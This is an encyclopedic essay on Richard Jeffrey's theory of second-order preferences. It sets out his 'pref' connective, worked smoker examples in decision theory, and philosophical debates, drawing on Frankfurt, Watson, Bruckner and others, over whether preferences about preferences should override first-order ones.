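# Richard Jeffrey's "Preference among Preferences": second-order desires in decision theory

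## Jeffrey's theory of preference and Frankfurt's second-order desires

A second-order preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, a smoker may prefer smoking to abstaining but wish that he preferred abstaining. Richard Jeffrey's "Preference among Preferences" (1974) discusses this example and extends his theory of rational decision to cover such cases. The idea that people want to have some desires and to be rid of others came from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay on free will.

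Decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires should fit together in choice, ordinarily describes a person by a ranking of the things he might do and the things that might happen. Two smokers may both rank smoking above abstaining, which is enough to predict that each will light his next cigarette. But the first would be glad to wake up without the taste for tobacco and might pay for a treatment that removed it, while the second is content with his habit and would refuse the treatment even if it were free. Their ranking of smoking and abstaining does not capture this difference. Reversing the first smoker's ranking or calling him indifferent would be wrong, since he does prefer to smoke. The theory needs to include his attitude to the ranking itself, which it can do only if a person's ranking can be one of the things he ranks.

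### Propositions, probability and desirability

Jeffrey had set out his theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In this theory, the objects of both belief and preference are propositions. Jeffrey treats a proposition as the set of possible situations in which it is true. For example, "It rains tomorrow" is the set of all situations in which it rains tomorrow, whatever else happens. A person has a probability for each proposition, a number between 0 and 1 that measures her confidence in it. She also has a utility for each fully detailed situation, a number that measures how much she would like things to turn out that way.

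The desirability of a proposition is the average utility of the situations in which it is true, weighted by their probability given that it is true. Jeffrey, in *Decision*, a later restatement of the theory, writes this as

des A = E(u | A)

where u is utility, E stands for the probability-weighted average (the "expectation"), and the upright bar means "given". A person prefers A to B when des A exceeds des B, and is indifferent when the two are equal.

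An example with invented figures shows how desirability is calculated. Suppose that if it rains tomorrow, a woman has a 25% chance of going to the beach, which she rates at −4, and a 75% chance of staying at home with a book, which she rates at 2. The desirability of rain is 0.25 × (−4) + 0.75 × 2, or 0.5. If it is sunny, she has an 80% chance of going to the beach, which she rates at 10, and a 20% chance of staying at home, which she rates at 3, so the desirability of sun is 8.6. She therefore prefers sun. The calculation does not depend on whether she can affect the weather. As Jeffrey remarks, people can prefer one kind of weather to another while knowing that they cannot affect it.

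Earlier decision theory had no such uniform treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) contrasts Jeffrey's theory with the 1954 theory of the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage separates states of the world, which the agent has beliefs about but cannot control, from outcomes, which she desires. An act is a rule that assigns an outcome to every state, and the agent's preferences are between acts. In Jeffrey's theory, an act is a proposition like any other, except that the agent can make it true. The encyclopedia counts this as a possible weakness, because the agent seems to view her own options from outside, as a third person would.

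Applying the theory to the smoker requires that outside view. "He prefers smoking to abstaining" is true in some possible situations and false in others, so it is a proposition, with a probability and a desirability like any other, whether or not he can change it. Jeffrey's 1974 article gave such propositions their own notation, a connective written "pref". Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, describes it as joining two sentences into a new and more complex proposition. As in the general theory, the ranking includes only propositions to which the agent gives a probability above zero, so a smoker who was absolutely certain of his preference for smoking could not rank the opposite preference against it.

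How desirable a preference is will depend on what the agent expects to come with it, and this can produce surprising results. Jeffrey's own example concerns a man who prefers death to dishonor and means to kill himself if he is dishonored. The man's probabilities and utilities for the four possible cases are these:

| | Dishonored today | Not dishonored today |
|---|---|---|
| Dead tomorrow | probability 0.33, utility 0 | probability 0.33, utility 1 |
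| Alive tomorrow | probability 0.01, utility −100 | probability 0.33, utility 10 |

Death has a desirability of 0.5, the average of the two cases in the top row. Dishonor has a desirability of −2.9 because, although nearly all its probability lies in the case with utility 0, the other case is terrible. So he prefers death to dishonor. He also prefers avoiding death to avoiding dishonor, since being alive tomorrow has a desirability of 6.8 and not being dishonored only 5.5. If he is alive tomorrow, he has almost certainly kept his honor too, whereas if he keeps his honor, he still has an even chance of being dead for some other reason. A preference for death over dishonor therefore doesn't imply a preference for avoiding dishonor over avoiding death. The smoker's case has the same structure, because whether he would welcome a preference for abstaining depends partly on how likely he thinks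 it is that he would then stop smoking.

Desirability measures how welcome it would be to learn that a proposition is true, which can differ from how much good it would do to make it true. Jeffrey illustrates the difference with a hypothesis about smoking that the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously in the 1950s. On this hypothesis, a gene inclines people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. In Jeffrey's version, a smoker gives himself a 30% chance of carrying the bad form of the gene. Carriers are 90% likely to continue smoking and 20% likely to get cancer; for non-carriers the figures are 50% and 1%. The smoker's probability of cancer is then 9.3% given that he continues and 2.5% given that he quits. On Jeffrey's utilities, quitting is more desirable by 1.8, because it is evidence that he lacks the bad form of the gene, even though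 it would not improve his health. If he already knew which form he had, continuing would be more desirable by more than 4, whichever form it was.

Cases like this led many philosophers to replace Jeffrey's rule for choosing acts with one based on what the acts cause. Jeffrey answered that Fisher's smoker faces no real decision, because he is trying to discover how his mind is already made up. The dispute matters much more when the smoker asks whether to take steps to acquire a preference than when he asks which preference he would be glad to find in himself.

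The theory places few demands on what a person prefers. Hájek, in *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey*, stresses that the probabilities and desirabilities are the agent's own, whatever their factual or moral justification. Her preferences must be consistent. For instance, if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. Beyond that, she can prefer almost anything. In Hájek's example, decision theory gives no grounds for criticizing someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched. The theory therefore permits a taste for tobacco. Any objection to it has to come from the smoker's other attitudes, and Jeffrey's framework can represent that objection only if it is itself a preference.

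### Frankfurt's persons and wantons

Frankfurt came to second-order desires from the philosophy of action. "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" is about what distinguishes persons from other creatures that have desires and make choices. Watson reprinted it in *Free Will* (1982) with his own essay "Free Agency" (1975), which offers a rival account.

Frankfurt defines a first-order desire as a desire to do or not to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have or not to have some desire. He uses "want" very broadly. Someone can want a thing even if he feels nothing about it, doesn't know that he wants it, or strongly prefers something else. Frankfurt uses "will" narrowly, to mean the desire that actually moves a person to act, or would move him if he acted.

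Given this definition of the will, wanting a desire might mean two things. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to feel a real inclination to take the drug, but he has no wish to take it, and might sensibly make sure that he could not take it once the craving came. The physician has a second-order desire, but he does not want his will to be any different. A man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to govern what he does has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, a desire that a particular desire be his will. He must already want to concentrate, since a desire he lacked could not move him, whereas the physician need not have any desire for the drug.

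Frankfurt holds that having second-order volitions is essential to being a person. A creature without them is a "wanton", who does not care which of his desires moves him to act. All nonhuman animals and very young children are wantons, and perhaps some adults are too. A wanton can reason well about how to get what he wants and can put off getting it, so he need not be stupid or impulsive.

Frankfurt illustrates the difference with two addicts who have the same physical addiction and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he has a second-order volition that the desire to refrain be the one that moves him to act. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that the force that moved him was not his own, although the desire for the drug was literally his. The wanton addict may have the same two desires,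 and may plan carefully to get his supply, but he does not care which desire prevails. Frankfurt adds a willing addict, who is delighted with his condition and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade. The unwilling addict lacks freedom of the will, which for Frankfurt means being free to have the will one wants. The willing addict also lacks it, since his desire for the drug would move him whether or not he wanted it to, but he takes the drug of his own free will because he wants to be moved by that desire.

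Jeffrey's two smokers resemble Frankfurt's unwilling and willing addicts, but they differ because Jeffrey works with preferences instead of desires. A person can have opposing desires, but a preference is a comparison, and no one can prefer smoking to abstaining and abstaining to smoking at the same time, because des A cannot be both greater and less than des B. The unwilling addict's desire to refrain, which Frankfurt counts among his first-order desires, therefore only lowers the desirability of taking the drug in Jeffrey's theory. The addict's siding with that desire has to be represented as a preference about his preferences.

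### Conflict, second-order preference and judgment

People who say they smoke but wish they did not may be describing any of several conditions. One is a conflict between first-order desires, such as wanting both a cigarette and healthy lungs. The wanton addict shows that such a conflict can be intense without involving any attitude to the desires themselves. In Jeffrey's theory, both considerations affect the utilities, which determine a single preference between smoking and not smoking, so a smoker who is badly torn and one who has hardly any doubts can have the same first-order preference.

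A second-order preference concerns which first-order preference to have, and it can exist without any conflict among first-order preferences. The physician wants to crave the drug but is single-minded about not taking it. An economics paper, *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, takes "preferring a preference" to mean preferring to behave as if one held it. This definition stays close to observable choice and may fit the smoker who mainly wants to stop, but it does not fit the physician, who wants the craving without the behavior.

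A judgment about what is best is different again. Watson argues that a person can want something without thinking it good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see no value in doing so, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Similarly, someone brought up to believe that divorce is wicked may remain averse to it after concluding that nothing justifies staying married. In both cases the judgment is about an action, hitting or divorcing. The squash player need not have any view about whether to be the sort of person who has such urges.

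A second-order preference doesn't require a judgment about what is best, either. Frankfurt says in a note that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously and on any basis, and that they express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. Another note in the essay describes a man who admires someone so much that he wants to be moved by whatever desires move his hero, without knowing what they are, so he can hardly have judged them on their merits. People can, however, judge desires themselves. Watson points out that most people would think it a loss to have their hunger removed and get their nourishment from tasteless capsules, so they judge the appetite itself worth having. But thinking a desire good to have is different from wanting to have it. A smoker could agree that a distaste for tobacco would be a good thing without wanting one.

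The online essay *Stanovich on CEV*, which discusses the cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich's work on reconciling conflicting preferences, asks how to tell a real second-order preference against smoking from a mere belief that it is good to think smoking bad. (CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought further.) The difference is hard to detect by introspection. A smoker who has absorbed the public health message may sincerely report the preference but have only the belief.

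How far judgment and preference can differ also depends on what a preference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists regard a preference as a judgment that one option is more desirable or more worth choosing, which then explains the choice, while many economists identify preferences with choices or dispositions to choose. If preferences are dispositions to choose, the smoker can consistently prefer smoking and think that abstaining is better. If they are judgments, a smoker who prefers to smoke has already judged smoking better, all things considered, and he can only object to having that preference.

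## How Jeffrey makes preferences the objects of preference

According to Moutafakis, Jeffrey claims that his notation allows a formal analysis of preferences about preferences, however one interprets the first-order preferences.

"Preference among Preferences" appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 1974. Jeffrey reprinted it with revisions in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), and again in his collection *Probability and the Art of Judgment* (1992).

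### The connective "pref"

Whether "A and B" is true depends only on whether A is true and whether B is true. Jeffrey's connective "pref" does not work this way, since knowing that a man smokes does not settle whether he prefers smoking. Moutafakis reports that Jeffrey put "pref" in the same grammatical category as the philosopher C. I. Lewis's symbol for strict implication, which means that one thing could not be true without another. Checking such a statement requires considering situations other than the actual one. So does checking a statement of preference, because a preference compares at least one thing that is not the case.

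Let S be the proposition that the smoker smokes, and not-S the proposition that he abstains. His first-order preference is

S pref not-S

This is itself a proposition, so it can stand on either side of another "pref". The smoker would rather prefer abstaining, which gives

(not-S pref S) pref (S pref not-S)

Let F be "he prefers smoking" (S pref not-S) and G be "he prefers abstaining" (not-S pref S). Both F and "G pref F" are true of the reluctant smoker. The contented smoker also prefers smoking, but "F pref G" is true of him. G is not simply the denial of F, because someone indifferent between smoking and abstaining would have neither preference.

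The reluctant smoker's state is consistent with the definition of desirability. It requires only that des S be greater than des not-S and that des G be greater than des F, which are comparisons between different pairs of propositions. The state can look contradictory because "he prefers abstaining" occurs in the description of a man who prefers smoking. But "G pref F" does not imply G, just as preferring sun to rain does not imply that the sun is shining. Philosophers dispute whether a rational person could be in this state, but denying that one could requires a further assumption about rationality.

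The notation also does not imply that the smoker acts against his preference. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021) cites Jeffrey's article for akrasia, or weakness of will, and groups it with other work on conflicts between a person's subjective preferences and his commitments or moral rules. Weakness of will usually means acting against one's better judgment, but a reluctant smoker who lights a cigarette does what he prefers to do. Any weakness lies in having a preference he would rather not have. The 2021 paper treats the second-order preference as new information for revising an initial ranking, whereas Jeffrey puts smoking, abstaining, F and G into a single ranking.

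Jeffrey's notation allows any number of nested preferences, though Stanovich suggests three levels as a realistic limit for most people. In a passage that *Stanovich on CEV* quotes, he imagines a smoker called John who prefers his preference for not wanting to smoke over his preference for smoking. In Jeffrey's notation this is "(G pref F) pref F". Stanovich thinks that such a third-order judgment can ratify the second-order one and add to the pressure on John to enter a treatment program or see his doctor. He also describes a case where John's wish to be rid of his preference for smoking is weaker than the preference itself. "Pref" cannot express this directly, because it shows which of two propositions ranks higher but not by how much. Expressing it would require comparing differences in desirability.

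### A smoker in numbers

An example with invented figures, which are not Jeffrey's, shows how a single set of probabilities and utilities can produce both preferences. Each situation includes what the smoker prefers as well as what he does. Leaving out indifference, there are four cases:

| | Smokes | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers smoking (F) | probability 0.75, utility 5 | probability 0.15, utility 1 |
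| Prefers abstaining (G) | probability 0.02, utility 0 | probability 0.08, utility 10 |

The utilities are the smoker's present ones, even for cases where his preference would be different. He now gives 10 to abstaining without wanting to smoke, but only 1 to abstaining while still preferring to smoke. He thinks it would be worst to go on smoking while preferring not to.

These figures give the following desirabilities:

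des S = (0.75 × 5 + 0.02 × 0) / 0.77 = 4.87

des not-S = (0.15 × 1 + 0.08 × 10) / 0.23 = 4.13

des F = (0.75 × 5 + 0.15 × 1) / 0.90 = 4.33

des G = (0.02 × 0 + 0.08 × 10) / 0.10 = 8

The smoker in Jeffrey's example prefers smoking (S) to abstaining (not-S), but he would rather prefer abstaining (G) than prefer smoking (F). Both preferences belong to a single ranking, which runs from most to least preferred as G, S, F, not-S.

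G ranks so high because the smoker thinks that if he preferred abstaining, he would have an 80% chance of doing so. If he thought the chance was below about 43%, des G would fall below des F and he would rather keep the preference he has. He therefore values the preference for abstaining mostly for the conduct that would probably come with it. Someone else might value the preference for its own sake, perhaps because he is ashamed of enjoying tobacco, and give a high utility even to the case in which he prefers abstaining but smokes. "G pref F" would be true of both men. The economic model in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* separates the two motives by starting with an agent who does not care about outcomes.

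### When abstaining is good news about oneself

A small change to the probabilities reverses the smoker's first-order preference. Suppose he becomes more confident that a person who prefers smoking will smoke. The probability that he prefers smoking and smokes rises from 0.75 to 0.80, and the probability that he prefers smoking but abstains falls from 0.15 to 0.10. Everything else stays the same, including the 90% probability that he prefers smoking. Now des S is 4.88 and des not-S is 5.00, so abstaining ranks higher.

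This is because abstaining has become better evidence of a preference he wants to have. Learning that he would abstain would raise his probability that he prefers abstaining from 10% to 35% on the original figures, and from 10% to 44% on the new ones. News of his abstaining becomes more welcome as his conduct follows his preference more reliably. The ranking changes when the probability of abstaining while preferring to smoke falls below about 0.106.

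This is the problem of Fisher's smoking gene, with an unknown preference in place of the unknown gene. If the smoker's choice today has no effect on what he prefers, he can hold the probability of F at 90% and ask how well each act would turn out. Smoking then has an average utility of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0, or 4.5, and abstaining has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9. Both versions of the example give these averages, so the reversal is due entirely to what abstaining would indicate about his preference. Here the better act is whichever one he prefers, whereas in Fisher's case the better act does not depend on whether he has the gene.

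The reversal also leaves the smoker confident of something false about his own preference. With the new figures, des not-S exceeds des S, so G is true of him, yet he gives it a probability of only 10%. This is not incoherent, since people do misjudge what they prefer, but it is odd for a man whose probabilities changed only a little and who has learned nothing new about his taste for tobacco.

One could avoid the result by letting F and G describe something other than the ranking by desirability, such as a craving or a habit of choosing. The smoker could then be right that he has the craving while ranking abstaining above smoking. But "prefers" would have different meanings in the table and in the comparison of des S with des not-S. "G pref F" would then be a preference about cravings, which is closer to Frankfurt's second-order desires than to Jeffrey's proposal.

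### Evaluating a preference one is sure one lacks

A smoker who is certain that he prefers smoking cannot rank G, because the formula for des G requires dividing zero by zero. So "G pref F" is not true of him, however much he regrets his habit.

Very little doubt is enough to avoid this. Suppose the smoker gives G a probability of one in a thousand but still thinks he would have an 80% chance of abstaining if G were true. Then des G is still 8. If he also keeps the original five-to-one odds of smoking over abstaining given F, des S is almost exactly 5 and des not-S is only 1.04, so abstaining no longer risks ranking higher as good news. A smoker who is nearly certain of F can thus have a stable preference for smoking and clearly wish to be without it. It is strange that he should lose this wish on becoming completely certain, since someone who has no doubt that he likes cigarettes can surely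 still consider what it would be like not to.

Osherson and Weinstein (2012), in *Preference Based on Reasons*, base a later logic of preference on considering what it would be like for a proposition to be true. To compare A and B, their agent imagines one situation in which A is true but which otherwise resembles his own, and another in which B is true, and compares their utilities. He does not average over all the situations in which each proposition is true. A selection function picks the situation that represents each proposition, and which situation it picks may depend on where the agent starts. The proposition must be possible, but the agent need not give it a positive probability.

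Osherson and Weinstein's preference formulas can contain other preference formulas, as Jeffrey's can. *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014), which uses a simpler version of the system, gives the example of a woman who would rather be lonely than prefer riches to love. She is comparing a condition, loneliness, with a preference, which is on a different level.

The four cases in the smoker's table illustrate the method. Suppose he is certain that he smokes and prefers smoking, a case with utility 5. To evaluate abstaining, he imagines abstaining with his present tastes, which has utility 1, so he prefers smoking. To evaluate G, he imagines preferring to abstain. If he imagines that he would then abstain, the utility is 10 and he prefers G to F. If he imagines that he would still smoke, the utility is 0 and he prefers to keep F. He needn't be uncertain about himself, but whether he prefers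 G to F depends on which situation he imagines, whereas Jeffrey's average weights both by their probability.

It might not help to require that the imagined situation differ from the smoker's own only in the ways it has to, a condition Osherson and Weinstein consider. If smoking and wanting to smoke count as separate facts, changing only the wanting leaves a man who smokes but prefers not to. That case has utility 0, so the smoker would want to keep his preference for smoking. The new preference was attractive because it would probably lead him to stop, and the condition excludes that consequence.

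Another of Osherson and Weinstein's conditions rules out the smoker's state. Suppose the same situation represents a given proposition wherever the agent starts, and a single ordering of situations determines which one it is. They prove that any preference that holds in one situation then holds in all of them. A man who prefers smoking would prefer it in every possible situation, so it would be impossible for him to prefer abstaining. In their logic any comparison with an impossible proposition is false, so "G pref F" would be false. Jeffrey's theory has a similar difficulty about certainty, but here the structure of the model excludes the alternative preference, whatever the agent believes.

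Without such conditions, the logic puts very few constraints on preferences. Osherson and Weinstein's axioms for the simpler system require preferences to be transitive, allow the agent to compare any two possible propositions, and let equivalent propositions replace each other. The remaining axioms are standard ones for possibility and necessity. No axiom requires people to approve of their own preferences.

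The 2012 system also allows a separate utility scale for each kind of reason, such as safety or cost, which suits the smoker's case. In one of Osherson and Weinstein's examples, a driver may have a financial reason for wanting there to be a safety reason to buy a low-powered car, because such cars are cheaper. Similarly, a smoker may find smoking more pleasant than abstaining but think it would be better for his health if abstaining were more pleasant. This describes an ordinary form of regret about smoking, and it involves two standards of comparison, whereas Jeffrey's "pref" uses one overall ranking. What the smoker wants all things considered still depends on how he combines pleasure with health.

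Osherson and Weinstein also describe a version closer to Jeffrey's, in which the agent ranks propositions directly, without needing a single situation to represent each one. The ranking can differ between situations, so the smoker can have the opposite preference in another situation. Unlike Jeffrey's theory, this version does not explain where the ranking comes from. It contains no probabilities, so it does not specify how, if at all, the smoker's beliefs about what he would do if he preferred abstaining affect whether he would welcome that preference.

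A logic of second-order preference can also rank people instead of situations. Say that Ann "likes" philosophers if she prefers every philosopher to everyone who is not one. She may also like those who like philosophers, which is a preference for people with a certain preference. This standard is much stricter than Jeffrey's, because a single philosopher whom Ann ranks below a non-philosopher makes "Ann likes philosophers" false, while desirability requires only a higher average. Such a logic suits choices of friends or colleagues, where other people's tastes matter. But a smoker might like people who like non-smokers without wanting to share their taste. The logic could describe a smoker's wish to change his own preference only if the people he ranks included versions of himself.

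## Whether a rational person can reject her own preferences, and which preference should win

Jeffrey's theory permits the reluctant smoker's preferences, but it permits almost any other consistent preferences too, so this is only weak evidence that he is rational.

### Whether a reluctant smoker can be rational

Jeffrey would describe the unwilling addict, who does not endorse or identify with her own preferences, as preferring not to have them. The philosopher Alejandro Pérez Carballo argued in 2018 that this fails as a model of the addict. He argues that plausible assumptions imply that a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences she actually has, so Jeffrey's description could fit only an irrational addict. He still thinks the addict's attitude needs explaining, and he considers two other ways to understand it.

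His conclusion requires some assumption beyond Jeffrey's theory, which the smoker in the earlier table satisfies. A simple argument, which is not Pérez Carballo's, illustrates the kind of assumption that would be enough. Suppose that preferences matter only for what they lead people to do. Smoking then has some utility s, and abstaining a lower utility t, whatever the smoker prefers. Let p be the chance that he smokes if he prefers smoking (F), and q the chance that he smokes if he prefers abstaining (G). Then

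des F − des G = (p − q)(s − t)

The difference between des F and des G is positive as long as preferring to smoke makes him more likely to smoke, so he must rank F above G. In the table, p is 0.83 and q is 0.20. If s is 5 and t is 1, des F is 4.33 and des G is 1.80. By his present standards, he would be worse off without his preference for smoking, because he would probably give up something he likes.

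A defender of Jeffrey can argue that the value of abstaining depends on what the smoker prefers. In the table, abstaining has a utility of 10 if he has no wish to smoke and 1 if he does. This is realistic, since an evening without cigarettes may be pleasant for someone who doesn't want to smoke and miserable for someone who does. Watson makes a similar point about appetites in *Free Agency*, where he says that someone who has never craved tobacco can hardly understand why anyone would finish a good meal by inhaling smoke.

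The smoker might also value a preference for its own sake. Suppose he thinks smoking is 4 units better than abstaining whichever he prefers, but is ashamed of his taste for tobacco and so adds 3 units to every case in which he prefers abstaining. Then des G rises from 1.80 to 4.80, which exceeds des F. He still prefers smoking, since des S is 5.08 and des not-S is 2.04. Adding any amount above 2.53 units, the original gap between des F and des G, would make him want to prefer abstaining.

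Neither man rejects his preference quite as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does. The man in the table thinks smoking is the better choice for someone with his tastes. He resembles a patient who prefers taking a painkiller to going without, but would rather not need it. The ashamed man thinks smoking would be better whatever his tastes were. The unwilling addict struggles against taking the drug while craving it. If he ranks refraining above taking it, he does not prefer the drug in Jeffrey's sense, and he acts against his preference when he gives in.

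Watson can describe this addict without mentioning preferences about preferences. He distinguishes a person's valuational system, which together with her factual beliefs produces her judgments about what to do all things considered, from her motivational system, which moves her to act. The two overlap a great deal, since a person who was never inclined to act on a value would not really hold it. But they can diverge, as they do in the addict. Jeffrey's model may therefore miss what is distinctive about the unwilling addict, even if a reluctant smoker can be perfectly rational.

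### The case for following the preferred preference

Even if the smoker's state is rational, he still has to decide whether to light the next cigarette. One view is that he should act on the preference he would rather have.

Frankfurt's account of identification supports this view. By siding with his desire to refrain, the unwilling addict makes that desire more truly his own than the craving. If acting well means doing what one really wants, he has more reason to act on the desire he identifies with, however strong the craving is. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard goes further, holding that a preference provides no reason to act unless the person endorses it at a higher level of reflection.

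*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 2009), first published in 1989, links second-order desires to value. Roughly, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, and to value a thing is to desire to desire it. A smoker who wants to want to abstain therefore values abstaining, even if his desire for a cigarette is stronger. If people should pursue what they value over what they merely desire, he should abstain. The requirement of ideal conditions weakens this argument, because what a person desires to desire today may differ from what he would desire to desire under those conditions, and only the latter is a value on Lewis's definition.

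In 1992 the philosopher Alfred Mele raised the possibility of a decision theory in which higher-order preferences always override competing lower-order ones. Under this rule, no craving, however strong, could justify a cigarette for a smoker who would prefer to prefer not smoking. A more moderate rule would give extra weight to the first-order preferences a person prefers to have, so a strong enough craving could still outweigh them. The economist Amartya Sen proposed in the 1970s that people rank their own preference rankings, but he did not make clear whether the higher ranking should affect choices in either of these ways.

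The most persuasive cases for giving second-order preferences priority involve prejudice. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) gives the example of people who have sexist or racist instincts and wish they did not. Suppose a manager prefers to hire men but wishes she did not. It would be absurd for her to weigh this preference against her disapproval of it and hire a man whenever the preference was strong enough. The trumping rule explains why she should disregard the preference.

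Which preference takes priority might also matter for measuring how well someone's life is going. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences*, a paper on economic agents, describes one person whose preferences alternate with her roles and goals, and another whose single preference changes with experience. Each may or may not identify with what she currently wants. An economist who looks only at either person's choices would treat a preference she embraces the same as one she regrets, and so could misjudge what is good for her.

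### Why being second-order is not enough

Watson objects that Frankfurt's account moves the problem up a level. He asks whether someone could be a wanton about his second-order desires too. Such a person might want to be rid of a craving but also to keep it, and not care which wish prevailed. Second-order volitions are themselves desires, so in Watson's view adding them to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders".

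Frankfurt replies that a person can commit himself decisively to one of his desires, after which no question about higher-order desires remains. This stops the regress, but it is unclear why a commitment should have more authority than the desires it concerns. The commitment might rest on a judgment about what is worth doing, but then that judgment could supply the authority by itself. If the commitment rests on nothing, a person could commit himself to a craving just as decisively.

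Knowing that a desire is second-order also doesn't tell us where it came from. Watson argues that people can be as estranged from the demands of their upbringing as from their appetites. Someone with a puritan education may judge sexual pleasure worthwhile and still feel guilty about pursuing it. He may wish he did not want it, and that wish may come only from his education. A rule that always favored the second-order desire would then favor his upbringing over his judgment.

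The philosopher A. C. W. Bethel describes a similar conflict. A man wants a Porsche but also wants to be rid of such desires. On reflection, he concludes that he ought to try to lose the second-order desire because it is spoiling his fun. Under the trumping rule, he should act as if he did not want the car, even though his considered judgment favors wanting it. A defender of the rule could treat that judgment as a third-order preference that trumps the second-order one. But a fourth-order preference could then trump the third, so the rule would give a stable answer only if the series happened to stop.

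Mele himself argues that higher-order desires are not decisive judgments about what it would be best to do. Donald Bruckner (2011) finds this hard to reconcile with letting them trump everything else. His example is Kara, whose second-order preference is to prefer spending now to saving now. Suppose she prefers saving, and wishes otherwise only because she finds big spenders glamorous. It seems foolish to conclude that she should spend her money. Giving her second-order preference extra weight, instead of letting it trump, is less extreme but has the same problem. If she were almost indifferent between spending and saving, the glamour of being a spender would be enough to settle what she should do.

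The examples that make second-order desires look authoritative may be misleading. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, compares a familiar case with its reverse. Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self. In the reversed case, she has a strong aversion to heroin but wishes she could lose the aversion and fit in with her friends. If rejecting a desire excluded it from the true self, the aversion would be excluded too. But Knobe reports that people tend to count a desire as part of someone's true self when it draws her toward something good, even if she rejects it.

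To keep heroin from influencing people's answers, Knobe describes a student torn between two majors. She stays up at night reading about the first but concludes, whenever she reflects, that she should study the second. He reports that most people regard her desire to study the first, which she does not endorse, as closer to her true self. These findings are about how people ordinarily think of the self, and do not settle what the student has most reason to study. She could regard the first subject as her real love and still be right to choose the other. But the findings do undermine one argument for giving priority to second-order preferences. That argument starts from the intuition that an addict's craving is alien to her and infers that it is alien because she rejects it.

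The hiring case has a similar weakness. The manager's prejudice would be a bad reason for hiring a man even if she were content with it, so acting on it is wrong whatever her second-order preference is. If she judges that hiring should be fair, that judgment already gives her a reason not to act on the prejudice. If she doesn't, and is merely embarrassed by her prejudice, her embarrassment poorly explains why she should ignore it.

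### One ranking for both kinds of preference

Bruckner instead puts second-order preferences into the person's single overall ranking, as Jeffrey does. A preference for having a certain preference is then like a preference for having a house or a friend. It gives a person reason to do things that would help bring about what she wants. It is therefore relevant to actions that change or maintain her first-order preferences, but not to actions that only serve ordinary ends. Kara's wish to be a spender might give her some reason to be around extravagant friends, but it gives her no reason to treat spending as though she already preferred it.

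This distinction matters in the smoker's case. If abstaining today would leave his taste for tobacco unchanged, it would give him a utility of only 1, against 5 for smoking. Under the trumping rule, he would abstain anyway, acting like the person he wants to be without having the tastes that make abstaining attractive. Similarly, a man who wishes he enjoyed opera has no reason yet to buy a season ticket, unless going would help him enjoy it.

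A treatment is different because it could change his taste. On the table's figures, replacing his preference for smoking with a preference for abstaining would be worth 3.67 units to him, the difference between des G and des F, assuming the treatment did not change what he would probably do given each preference. If it had an even chance of working and he would otherwise certainly keep his present preference, it would be worth about 1.83. He should accept it if its drawbacks amount to less than that. His second-order preference matters but has limited weight, and he can trade it off against money or discomfort.

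Many ordinary actions also affect preferences, so Bruckner's restriction excludes less than it may appear to. For example, each cigarette may help maintain the habit. Suppose the utilities in the table are values for a single day, and abstaining today would make the smoker lose his taste for tobacco sooner. He loses 4 units by abstaining today and gains 3.67 for each day with the new preference, so abstaining is worthwhile if it brings the change forward by more than about 1.1 days. In that case he prefers, all things considered, to abstain today, and "prefers smoking" describes only his taste for it. Second-order preferences can therefore affect whether he smokes the next cigarette, but only because smoking it influences what he will later prefer.

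Another reason not to ignore the craving entirely is that, as Watson notes, an unsatisfied desire can cause suffering. This gives a person a reason to get rid of the desire, either by satisfying it or in some other way, such as taking a cold shower. A smoker who sees nothing good in tobacco still has this reason to relieve his craving. But it supports using a nicotine patch at least as much as smoking a cigarette, so it differs from the reason of someone who thinks smoking is worthwhile. A single ranking can take both reasons into account, whereas a strict trumping rule would give the craving no weight.

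*An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* presents a formal model in which an agent revises her ranking of options according to her second-order preferences, which are preferences over the individual comparisons that make up the ranking. Suppose a woman prefers a career in law to one in medicine, and medicine to teaching, and then adopts a commitment that puts teaching above law. She cannot keep all three comparisons, because they form a cycle. If she cares more about keeping her preference for law over medicine, she can give up her preference for medicine over teaching. In this model, second-order preferences have authority over which first-order preferences to keep, which is compatible with Bruckner's view that they have none over ordinary choices.

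### What reflective endorsement adds

When Bruckner presented Kara's case, Luc Bovens suggested that her second-order preference was only provisional, and that she might not hold it all things considered. Bruckner agrees that the preference carries little force, but he prefers to distinguish a mere second-order preference from a fully reflective evaluative judgment about a first-order preference. Kara may want to prefer spending and yet judge, on reflection, that her preference for saving is a good one to have.

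Bruckner had used reflective endorsement as a standard in earlier work on adaptive preferences, which people form in response to what is available to them. The usual example is the fox in Aesop's fable, who cannot reach some grapes and decides that he does not want them. Bruckner argues that such a preference is rational provided that the agent would endorse it at a higher level if she reflected on it, even if she never has. An injured runner may come to prefer swimming only because she can no longer run, and may never consider whether she approves of the change. Her new preference still meets the standard if she would approve of it on reflection.

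Because the test concerns what a person would endorse on reflection, it can favor a first-order preference over a second-order preference she actually has. The man in Bethel's example wishes he did not want a Porsche, but on reflection he would endorse wanting it. His desire for the car therefore passes the test, although his second-order preference would override it under the trumping rule. The test also applies when a person has no second-order preference about a first-order one, as is probably true of most people's taste in breakfast cereals.

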